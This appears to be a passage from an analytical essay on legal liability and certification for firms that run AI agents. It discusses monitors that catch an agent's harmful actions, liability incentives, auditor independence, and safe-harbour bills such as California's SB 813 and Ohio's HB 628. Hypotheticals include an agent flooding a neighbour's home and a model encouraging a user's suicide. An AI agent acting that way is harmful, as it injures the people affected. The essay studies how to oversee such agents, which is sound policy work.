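The idea builds on the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't usually fall on people unless someone has been careless. Many American states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

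Ramakrishnan offers two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- The model behaves much as a human would, and its conduct would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, such as a crime or a deliberate wrong.
- The model violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people.

A model that encourages a user to kill himself would meet either definition. The flood probably meets the second definition, since people can expect the building next door not to flood their home, though it does not resemble a deliberate crime. Under this rule, the neighbour could get the case to a jury even in the first version of the accident, where nobody can point to an obvious mistake.

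Ramakrishnan wrote the rule for the developers of AI models. Extending it to firms that use the models calls for more caution, because AI agents sometimes cause harm even when everyone is careful, so an accident is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel is. Suppose half of all firms use a 90% monitor and have ten accidents a year each, while the other half carelessly use a 70% monitor and have 30. The careless firms would have had ten each anyway, so carelessness caused 20 of every 40 accidents. The accident alone therefore makes it only 50% likely that carelessness was the cause, and a victim must show more than 50%.

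This is also a good reason to let the firm's monitor count in its defence, because evidence about the monitor helps the jury tell the two kinds of firm apart. But having a monitor should not be enough for the judge to dismiss the case. Any firm can buy one, and if victims had to prove that the monitor was inadequate before reaching a jury, they would need the same scarce experts that the rule is meant to make unnecessary.

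At trial, the firm should have to prove more than that it bought a monitor. It has the test results, the alert logs and the record of who responded, so it is fair to expect the firm to produce them. In the first version of the accident, those records could win the case for the firm. In the third, they would show the jury that the monitor had warned the firm about the valve before the water reached the neighbour's home.

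## How liability rules change the incentive to oversee AI

Firms have a reason to prevent accidents they expect to pay for, but if they expect any monitoring tool to protect them in court regardless of how well it works, they have a reason to buy the cheapest one.

Suppose the firm in the running example can choose between two monitors. Without either, its agent would cause 100 accidents a year, each costing $50,000.

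| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Accidents it misses | 5 | 20 |
| Harm to outsiders | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $650,000 | $1,050,000 |

Monitor A is the better choice overall, because the extra $350,000 prevents $750,000 of harm. But the firm will choose it only if it has to pay for enough of that harm.

If having any monitor were a complete defence, the firm would pay only the purchase price, so it would choose B over A. It would have no reason to spend even $50,000, because a $5,000 program that caught almost nothing would protect it just as well. If the firm were strictly liable for all the harm, its costs would equal the totals in the last row, and buying A would save it $400,000.

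Real firms usually fall between these extremes. Some victims never sue, others can't prove what went wrong, and a firm may run out of money before it has paid them all. If the firm pays a share *p* of the harm, it buys A when (in thousands of dollars)

400 + 250*p* < 50 + 1,000*p*

This is true when *p* is more than about 47%. If the firm pays for 40% of the harm, A costs it $500,000 and B $450,000. If it pays for 50%, A costs $525,000 and B $550,000.

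### When courts can judge the monitor

Under a negligence rule, the result depends on how well courts can tell the two monitors apart. If a court can measure both, a firm that chooses B is negligent under the Hand test, while a firm that chooses A owes nothing for its five remaining accidents.

The firm with B has 20 victims. If A catches everything that B does, A would have protected 15 of them, or 75%, so all 20 can prove causation and the firm owes them $1 million. The firm would be better off paying $400,000 for A.

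Under a negligence rule, buying A remains cheaper as long as more than 35% of B's victims recover their losses. This threshold is lower than the 47% under strict liability because a careful firm no longer pays for the accidents that A misses. Negligence can therefore give firms a stronger incentive to buy A when few victims succeed in court, although A's five victims get nothing.

If courts can't judge monitors at all, they might accept any monitor as reasonable care, in which case the firm will buy B. Or they might in effect guess, so that the firm's chance of losing the case is the same with either monitor. The firm then buys A only if that chance is above 47%, just as if it were strictly liable for part of the harm.

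Courts will more often judge monitors imperfectly. If they wrongly find a firm that uses A careless 20% of the time, A's expected cost rises to $450,000. The firm will still buy A if courts find a firm that uses B careless more than 40% of the time. Test results and alert logs that help courts tell the monitors apart strengthen the firm's incentive to buy A, even if damages stay the same.

Negligence may also fail to discourage a firm from running the agent too much. Suppose the agent earns the firm $500,000 a year before monitoring and accident costs. With A, the firm keeps $100,000 while outsiders lose $250,000. Strict liability would turn that profit into a loss of $150,000, and the firm would probably switch the agent off.

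Ramakrishnan gives the textbook example of a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call it careless. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would be less lenient with AI developers, because they can treat releasing a dangerous system as careless in itself if the remaining risk is unreasonable. A court could reason the same way about a firm that runs an agent, but it would have to weigh all the agent's benefits, including its value to customers, which is harder than comparing two monitors.

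### Reputation as a bond

A court that can't judge a monitor might rely on a certifier's opinion. The firm could then save $350,000 a year by finding a certifier willing to say B is as good as A.

*Gatekeeper theory*, which legal scholars developed in the 1980s to explain the role of auditors and similar firms, offers a reason why a certifier would refuse to lie for a client. The certifier's reputation works like a deposit that it loses if it is caught lying. Suppose a certifier has 200 clients who each pay $50,000 a year, and a scandal would drive away 10% of them. Losing one dishonest client would cost it $50,000 a year, while a scandal would cost it $1 million a year. Lying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 5%.

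That chance may well be below 5%, because outsiders often can't tell that a checker has failed. Langenbucher describes other weaknesses in the theory. One client's fees can be worth more to a checker than its whole reputation, especially if the checker also sells that client consulting. In the example, a client that buys $2 million of consulting a year is worth more than the certifier would lose in a scandal. New AI checkers have little reputation to lose and may attract clients by being lenient.

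Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), study the outside lawyers, accountants and consultants who help companies obey the law. They argue that a failure damages a gatekeeper's reputation only if the damaging information comes out and spreads, and people believe it and blame the gatekeeper rather than the client. A gatekeeper may also want the public to see it as strict and the managers who hire it to see it as lenient.

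Eckstein and Shapira say they know of no evidence that checkers lose later business because of compliance failures, but also that nobody has studied the question systematically. As an example, they note that PwC remained JPMorgan's auditor after the bank paid $1.7 billion in 2014 for failing to report suspicious transactions connected to Bernie Madoff's fraud. This is weak evidence, since the bank's failure doesn't prove that its auditor did anything wrong.

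Making certificates compulsory could weaken the bond further. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that when clients must buy a checker's approval, checkers compete on price instead of integrity.

### Strict liability or fault?

If reputation doesn't keep checkers honest, the threat of paying victims might. Scholars disagree about whether that liability should depend on fault.

Partnoy and others favour a modified form of strict liability, usually with a limit on the amount. According to Langenbucher, their main example is the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide what a careful checker would have done, and the checker's contract with its client cannot block claims from outsiders.

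Other scholars prefer negligence combined with public supervision. They worry, among other things, that a strictly liable checker may be unable to tell honest clients from dishonest ones. Suppose a certifier has 100 clients and expects ten dishonest ones to cost it $1 million each in damages. If it can't identify them, it has to charge everyone another $100,000. If 40 honest clients then leave, the surcharge for the remaining 60 rises to about $167,000, which may drive out more honest clients.

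Negligence claims also produce information. To win, a victim has to find out what the checker did, and the public may learn it too. Eckstein and Shapira value lawsuits against checkers more for this information than for the compensation, because reputation can't work as a deterrent without it.

Neither the United States nor Germany has made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. Langenbucher argues that strict liability would suit AI checkers even less. Auditors broadly agree on when an error in the accounts is "material", whereas experts still disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable". Checkers will therefore make more mistakes and be expensive to insure.

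She also expects the public to read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. A checker hired to look for bias may never see evidence of a security flaw, in which case its client could have prevented the resulting harm more cheaply than the checker could. Strict liability could also lead checkers to demand more precautions than are worthwhile.

Unsettled standards are also a problem for negligence. To decide whether an AI audit was careless, a court has to know what a careful one looks like, and experts disagree about that. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether the audit was careless.

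This reply is strongest when the certifier makes a narrow claim that it could test. Suppose it reports that a monitor caught 90% of a particular set of harmful actions, and someone who repeats the test finds that it catches only 70%. The certifier ran the test and chose the words, so it can't blame limited access or the public's misunderstanding. Making it pay for the resulting harm, up to a limit, seems fair. But Langenbucher's objections are convincing when the claim is broad, such as that an agent was "adequately supervised". A certifier strictly liable for that claim would in effect be insuring whatever the client did next.

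Langenbucher proposes disclosure and independence rules instead. Checkers would publish their methods, and each client would receive a certificate or score that didn't reveal confidential details. Accreditation rules, modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies, would stop checkers from designing the systems they assess or selling advice that compromises their judgment. Companies would also need people who can explain a checker's findings to directors who aren't engineers. She accepts that publishing methods could deprive checkers of a competitive advantage and lock in standards too early.

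These measures would help courts distinguish A from B, but they would not compensate anyone. The client would also still choose and pay the checker.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when clients lose that control. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can decertify dishonest auditors.

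Judging by their prices, many auditors seemed not to be doing the work. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

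- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of these factories too. The auditors had reported that 93% of them met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

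The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. It also depended partly on a few very high readings under the old system. Duflo and colleagues believed these readings were genuine, but reducing their influence shrank the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

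The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Could the same system work for AI?

AI certification has the same central problem, because the client usually chooses and pays the certifier. A regulator or group of insurers could collect fees from firms that run AI agents, assign each firm a certifier, and pay a second laboratory to repeat a fifth of the tests. If a test costs $50,000, the repeat tests would add an average of $10,000 per certificate, a small expense if it stops a firm from passing off B as A.

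Re-checking works best when two people can measure the same thing. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges that re-checked their work used the same technology and standard procedures. The share of harmful actions that a monitor catches in a fixed, secret test set would be almost as easy to re-check, unlike a judgment that a firm's oversight is "adequate". Assigning checkers at random also requires enough qualified ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while AI certification is much newer and has few settled methods.

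The re-checker also needs access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed documents from 12 African AI evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and few of these evaluators resembled a certifier hired by its client. But the lesson applies to certifiers too, because assigning a certifier at random achieves little if the client can withhold its logs after a bad report.

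Honest reports must also have consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories, so factory owners had good reason to fear an accurate reading. AI firms in most industries face no equivalent threat. Liability could create that threat if courts used the re-checks as evidence of a monitor's quality.

### Buying checks for deniability

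A firm may pay for a check because it will look good in court, whether or not it prevents accidents. Eckstein and Shapira argue that corporate managers use outside advisers to gain "plausible deniability". The managers say they relied on the advisers, and the advisers say they relied on what the managers told them. In the example, the firm would buy B along with a flattering certificate and still save most of the cost of A.

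Public enforcers often treat companies more leniently for hiring outside experts. The main proposed remedy is to allow this leniency only if the expert faces a real threat of liability or at least has to disclose its work. A court could treat AI certificates similarly, giving them little weight unless the certifier accepts some liability to victims or publishes its tests. A small certifier that couldn't afford the liability could still publish its tests.

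Eckstein and Shapira also want courts to hold some checkers liable for deliberately avoiding learning the truth (wilful blindness). They admit that judges might apply this rule with hindsight, so they would still require proof of bad faith.

Eckstein and Shapira also propose giving shareholders easier access to company records about outside checkers. This would help less with AI accidents, because shareholders profit when the firm buys B and outsiders suffer the harm. Eckstein and Shapira acknowledge that shareholders sometimes benefit from lenient checks.

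### Reasons not to investigate

The threat of liability can also discourage a firm from finding out how well its monitor works. Suppose a firm with monitor B had 20 accidents last year, but only two victims have enough evidence to win $50,000 each. A new test would show why the monitor missed all 20 and help the firm prevent ten accidents next year.

Suppose a test would prevent ten accidents next year that would cause outsiders $500,000 of harm. If one victim in ten can normally prove a claim, preventing those accidents saves the firm only $50,000 in damages. But the test report could help 18 of last year's victims, who couldn't otherwise prove their claims, win $900,000. A firm that cares only about its own costs therefore won't run the test.

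Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face this problem because their own research can help victims prove what caused an injury. It can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. But developers also have an incentive to test, because they can cite the tests as proof that they took care, as OpenAI has done in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit. It is uncertain which incentive is stronger in practice, and Ramakrishnan offers no measurements for AI companies.

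Strict liability probably wouldn't remove a firm's incentive to keep poor records. A victim would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is harder without good records, and evidence that the firm knew about the danger could still increase the damages. Under negligence, a firm that deliberately keeps no logs at least risks being found careless.

As a remedy, Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that applies before an accident, in which government bodies or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate the risks. For firms that use monitors, a simple version would require them to test each monitor every few months and keep the results. Courts can already treat a failure to test as careless, but the victim then has to prove what the test would have found, which is difficult when nobody ran it.

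### Excessive caution by checkers

A checker that pays for accidents but not for precautions may demand too many precautions. Suppose a certifier is liable for all of its client's accidents and insists on an extra safeguard. Each year, the safeguard costs the client $300,000 and prevents two accidents that would have cost the certifier $100,000 in total. The certifier benefits from the safeguard even though it costs three times as much as it saves.

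A client whose certifier is too strict could ordinarily find a less demanding one. Random assignment would prevent this, and would also stop clients from shopping for a lenient certifier. Re-checks could discourage certifiers from exaggerating or hiding risks, as long as the scheme penalised both.

Eckstein and Shapira suggest that courts cap the damages a checker owes at a percentage of its earnings, and reduce them further to reflect the client's share of the fault. They deny that the danger of excessive caution justifies almost never holding checkers liable.

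Their limits would reduce the incentive but not remove it. If the certifier paid for only 20% of the harm, the safeguard would save it $20,000 instead of $100,000, but the certifier still wouldn't pay any of the $300,000. A negligence rule works better here if the court can follow the calculation. A certifier that explains why the safeguard isn't worth its cost has taken reasonable care, and owes nothing if one of the two accidents then happens.

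## Should certification protect a firm from lawsuits?

A law could reward good oversight directly by limiting lawsuits against firms that hold an approved certificate. This would be a *safe harbour*, a rule that shields firms from some or all liability if they meet stated conditions.

### Four effects of a certificate

Suppose the building manager's AI agent floods the neighbour's home, and the manager has a valid certificate for its oversight of the agent. The certificate could affect the neighbour's claim in any of four ways.

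| Effect | What happens in court | What the neighbour must prove about the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury weighs the certificate with everything else | It was probably careless |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the firm was careful until the neighbour shows otherwise | It was careless, sometimes with stronger proof than usual |
| Affirmative defence | The firm wins if it proves that it was certified and met any other conditions | An exception applies, such as intentional harm |
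| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim, however careless the firm was | No proof is enough |

A presumption that a certified firm took reasonable care may change less than it seems to, because a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. If the presumption disappears as soon as the victim offers contrary evidence, it mainly hurts victims whose only evidence is the accident itself, like the man hit by a falling barrel in *Byrne v Boadle*.

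A stronger presumption requires "clear and convincing" evidence to overcome it. Courts don't give this standard a number, but suppose it means 75% certainty. A jury that thought the firm was 65% likely to have been careless would then have to find for the firm, even though the neighbour would have won without the presumption.

The difference between a defence and immunity is also unclear. A firm has to prove a defence, and may have to hand over documents first. But once it has proved that it was certified, whether it was careless no longer matters.

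### California's SB 813

The best-known proposal comes from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent certification of AI. According to MeriTalk, Fathom's chief strategy officer, Andrew Freedman, described an optional certificate that would help a developer show in a negligence case that it had "met a standard of care". Fathom sponsored SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney.

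The first version of SB 813 went much further than Freedman's description. California's attorney general would have approved private certifiers to check that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practice. If a certified model or application caused harm, its certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity".

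The defence would have protected both the developer of a certified product and the firms that used it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

Certifiers could withdraw a certificate, and the attorney general could remove a certifier that misled the state, lost its independence or approved a product that caused significant harm. But the defence depended on whether the product was certified when the injury happened, so withdrawing the certificate afterwards would have helped future victims but not the pedestrian's family.

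In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of care that covered only developers and could be rebutted by admissible evidence. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's main provisions as of January 2026, and they include no protection from lawsuits.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm. A state agency has until 2028 to decide how to designate expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. Firms do not have to hire one, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

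California therefore chose the weakest of the four effects, which is close to how most American courts already treat compliance with standards. The clause could still help a firm whose opponent argues that the jury should not hear about an audit. But it applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under the new law, so it may have little effect until the agency finishes identifying them.

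### Ohio, Illinois and Congress

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would give firms more protection. The state would license each certifier to verify particular risks. A firm would get a presumption against liability only if its AI was verified at the time of the injury and the injury arose from one of the verified risks (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*).

To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct on a fixed list, and equally strong evidence that it caused the injury. The list includes:

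- reckless or intentional misconduct
- misleading the certifier
- breaking a promise to the certifier or a condition of the verification
- hiding newly discovered risks or known weaknesses in the safeguards
- failing to make corrections that the certifier ordered

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. If the building manager's staff carelessly ignored the alert about the valve, the neighbour would have to show that the staff had also broken a promise to the certifier or a condition of the verification. HB 628 therefore works more like a conditional defence than the presumption California considered. If there is a two-in-three chance that a better monitor would have protected the victim, the victim meets the ordinary standard of proof for causation but would probably not meet the higher one.

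Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from claims over the largest disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Particle.news' *Anthropic Challenges OpenAI-Backed Illinois Bill to Limit AI Liability* reports that a developer would qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, as long as it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could therefore qualify with a safety protocol it wrote itself. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026).

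In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would make the largest developers hire a licensed certifier twice a year. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

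Anthropic circulated its own draft bill that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves, that only a federal court could block a model, and that state courts could not suspend one because of catastrophic risk.

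These terms are about stopping a dangerous model rather than compensating its victims. Preventing a state court from suspending a model would not by itself prevent the court from awarding damages later. The exact wording will matter, and Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state law.

Some members of Congress want more liability instead. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want to make the makers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse under civil and criminal law. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed certification and liability together, according to Semafor, so certification does not have to reduce liability.

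### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act also contains a presumption, but it concerns regulation rather than compensation. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show why the system falls short.

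The presumption does not protect a company from claims by people its AI has injured. According to the Act's introductory text, existing rights to compensation remain fully applicable. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a company that breaks a safety rule can face a presumption against it, but following the rules creates no presumption in its favour.

For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does its own conformity assessment. Notified bodies, the kind of organisation that approved PIP's breast implants, assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

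A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors. It may not help design or sell high-risk AI systems, or offer consulting that would compromise its judgment. It must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless a member state takes on the liability, but the Act sets no minimum amount. The lack of a minimum is an obvious weakness, given that PIP's own insurance was far too small to compensate its victims.

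An amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, European courts will have little experience of how these assessments affect claims for damages.

### The argument for a safe harbour

Supporters of legal protection mainly argue that courts are slow, that experts can set standards in advance, that the state can keep certifiers honest, and that firms will avoid outside scrutiny without a reward.

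#### Courts are slow

Freedman imagines a jury deciding whether a developer took enough care ten years earlier. Fathom adds that by the time a case reaches court, the technology may have changed so much that companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do now. The Tesla litigation supports this complaint, since the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

California's trial lawyers replied that courts can already consider whether a company followed a certifier's standards. The company can use good standards to show that it took care, and the victim should be able to argue that the standards were poor.

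This is the better argument. A dated certificate with the test results attached would help a jury judge an old decision fairly. The jury needs to be able to read the certificate, but the law doesn't have to make the jury agree with it.

#### Experts can set standards in advance

Experts can update a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The Senate committee objected that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex AI system. The Reason Foundation warned in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

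Ohio's bill offers a partial answer by limiting the protection to the risks the certifier verified. A certificate for payments would not protect the building manager from a claim over a flood. A standard can also set a test for a known danger, such as how many of 500 fake invoices a monitor must catch. Writing a test for an agent's unexpected behaviour is much harder, so a certificate that an agent is "safe" in general should carry less weight.

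#### The state can keep certifiers honest

Certifiers competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Under the first version of SB 813, each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the worst penalty it could have faced was losing its approval. Fathom hoped to become one of the few certifiers. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

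*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American regulator of financial auditors. This body could set standards, fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that a system with repeat checks can work, but none of the American proposals described here would assign certifiers at random, as that experiment did. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) also points to a shortage of qualified auditors.

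#### Firms will otherwise avoid scrutiny

An audit is expensive and may uncover problems that a victim can later use in court. SB 813 no longer offered firms protection from lawsuits when TechNet, a technology trade group, complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

Suppose a firm has ten accidents a year, each costing $50,000, and half of the victims recover their losses. A thorough certifier would cost $200,000 a year, including the improvements it demands, and would prevent six of the accidents. A lenient certifier would cost $50,000 a year and prevent none. Now suppose a new law makes certified firms so hard to sue that only 20% of their victims recover their losses.

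| Firm's choice | Accidents | Firm's yearly cost before the law | Firm's yearly cost after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 10 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Thorough certificate | 4 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Lenient certificate | 10 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

Without the new law, the firm rejects the thorough certifier, even though spending $200,000 would prevent $300,000 of harm. If only thorough certifiers exist, the law leads the firm to choose one, which saves six people from an accident. But if a lenient certifier is available, the firm will choose that one instead. There will still be ten accidents, and the victims will bear $400,000 of the harm rather than $250,000.

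The argument for protection depends mainly on whether the state can exclude lenient certifiers. If it can't, protection makes victims worse off without making anyone safer.

A legislature could instead make audits compulsory. In May 2026, Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a bill that requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Auditors could still be too lenient, but the victims of a badly audited firm would keep their right to sue. Supporters of protection can fairly reply that compulsory audits of every small firm with an AI agent would cost too much. For those firms, a modest presumption might be a reasonable compromise once certifiers have a good record.

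### Should the law protect auditors too?

Brundage and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits will discourage auditors from examining the most dangerous systems. Auditors have much less money than the companies they audit, and their potential liability may be far larger than their fees. A company could also sue an auditor whose honest report damaged its sales or share price.

They therefore see value in a limited safe harbour for auditors. It would protect good-faith testing under disclosed rules, as long as the auditor followed best practice, disclosed problems responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. It would also stop companies from suspending the accounts of legitimate testers. The auditor would have to show it had met these conditions, so this would not be blanket immunity.

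They mainly warn of a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover. Suppose Ohio's presumption protects the building manager, and the certifier that carelessly approved its monitor for valves is immune. The neighbour can't prove anything on Ohio's list. Even if the manager was careless too, the neighbour bears the $50,000 loss unless the monitor's vendor is liable.

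Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that conduct or promote AI audits, including Fathom and UL Solutions, the commercial successor to the Underwriters' Laboratories that approved Allen Hempstead's fire extinguisher. They have a stake in auditors' legal risks, which makes their warning about the gap more persuasive.

It is easy to justify protecting an auditor from lawsuits by the company it criticised. If developers could sue over every unfavourable report, auditors would write fewer of them, and the public would get fewer warnings. Protection from lawsuits by people a product has injured is harder to justify, because the auditor may have approved that product. A cap on damages would address the auditor's fear of ruin while still letting victims sue. If the law also protects the auditor's client, the cap should be high enough, and the auditor well enough insured, for most victims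 to be paid in full.

### Conditions for keeping the protection

**Independence.** The final version of SB 813 lets a firm pay its certifier, but the payment can't depend on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule. These rules stop a firm from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the firm can still hire a more lenient certifier the following year. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that prevent clients from shopping around, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. A firm that changes certifiers after a failed audit should also have to disclose the failure to the new certifier.

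Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from limited checks that rely heavily on what the company says to an audit that could rule out serious deception. They think the best current practice reaches the first level and the top two are not yet feasible. A certifier today may therefore miss a lie, so a firm that lied to its certifier should lose its protection, as it would in Ohio.

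**Re-testing.** An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, so annual audits are too infrequent for a monitor that changes every week. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal to evaluate models every four months, but a monitor updated weekly would change about 17 times between evaluations. The Hand test already favours a short check after each update, and a safe harbour could suspend protection if the monitor failed that check or the firm skipped it. Giving the agent control of something new, such as the water valves, should require a fuller assessment.

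The certifier needs to hear about accidents and near misses, because they may show that its tests were too easy. Firms may hesitate to report them, since a victim's lawyer could ask for the reports. A safe harbour can encourage reporting by protecting only firms that report promptly. But the reports should remain available to victims, or a firm could hide evidence by sending it to its certifier.

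**Known defects.** Suppose an engineer warns the building manager in March that the monitor ignores commands to the valves. Nobody fixes the defect, and the flood happens in June. Under the first version of SB 813, the certificate would have protected the manager because the manager did not intend the flood. Ohio's bill would remove the protection if the manager had hidden the defect from the certifier, but the neighbour would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. The manager has the emails and logs, so it would be fairer to make the manager prove that it reported and fixed the defect.

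A firm could avoid that rule by making sure it never learned about any defects. The Senate committee feared this because the first version of SB 813 gave firms a reason not to examine the certified products they used. A safe harbour should therefore also exclude defects that the required tests would have revealed. If the manager skipped the test of the valve commands in March, its legal position in June should be the same as if the engineer had sent the warning.
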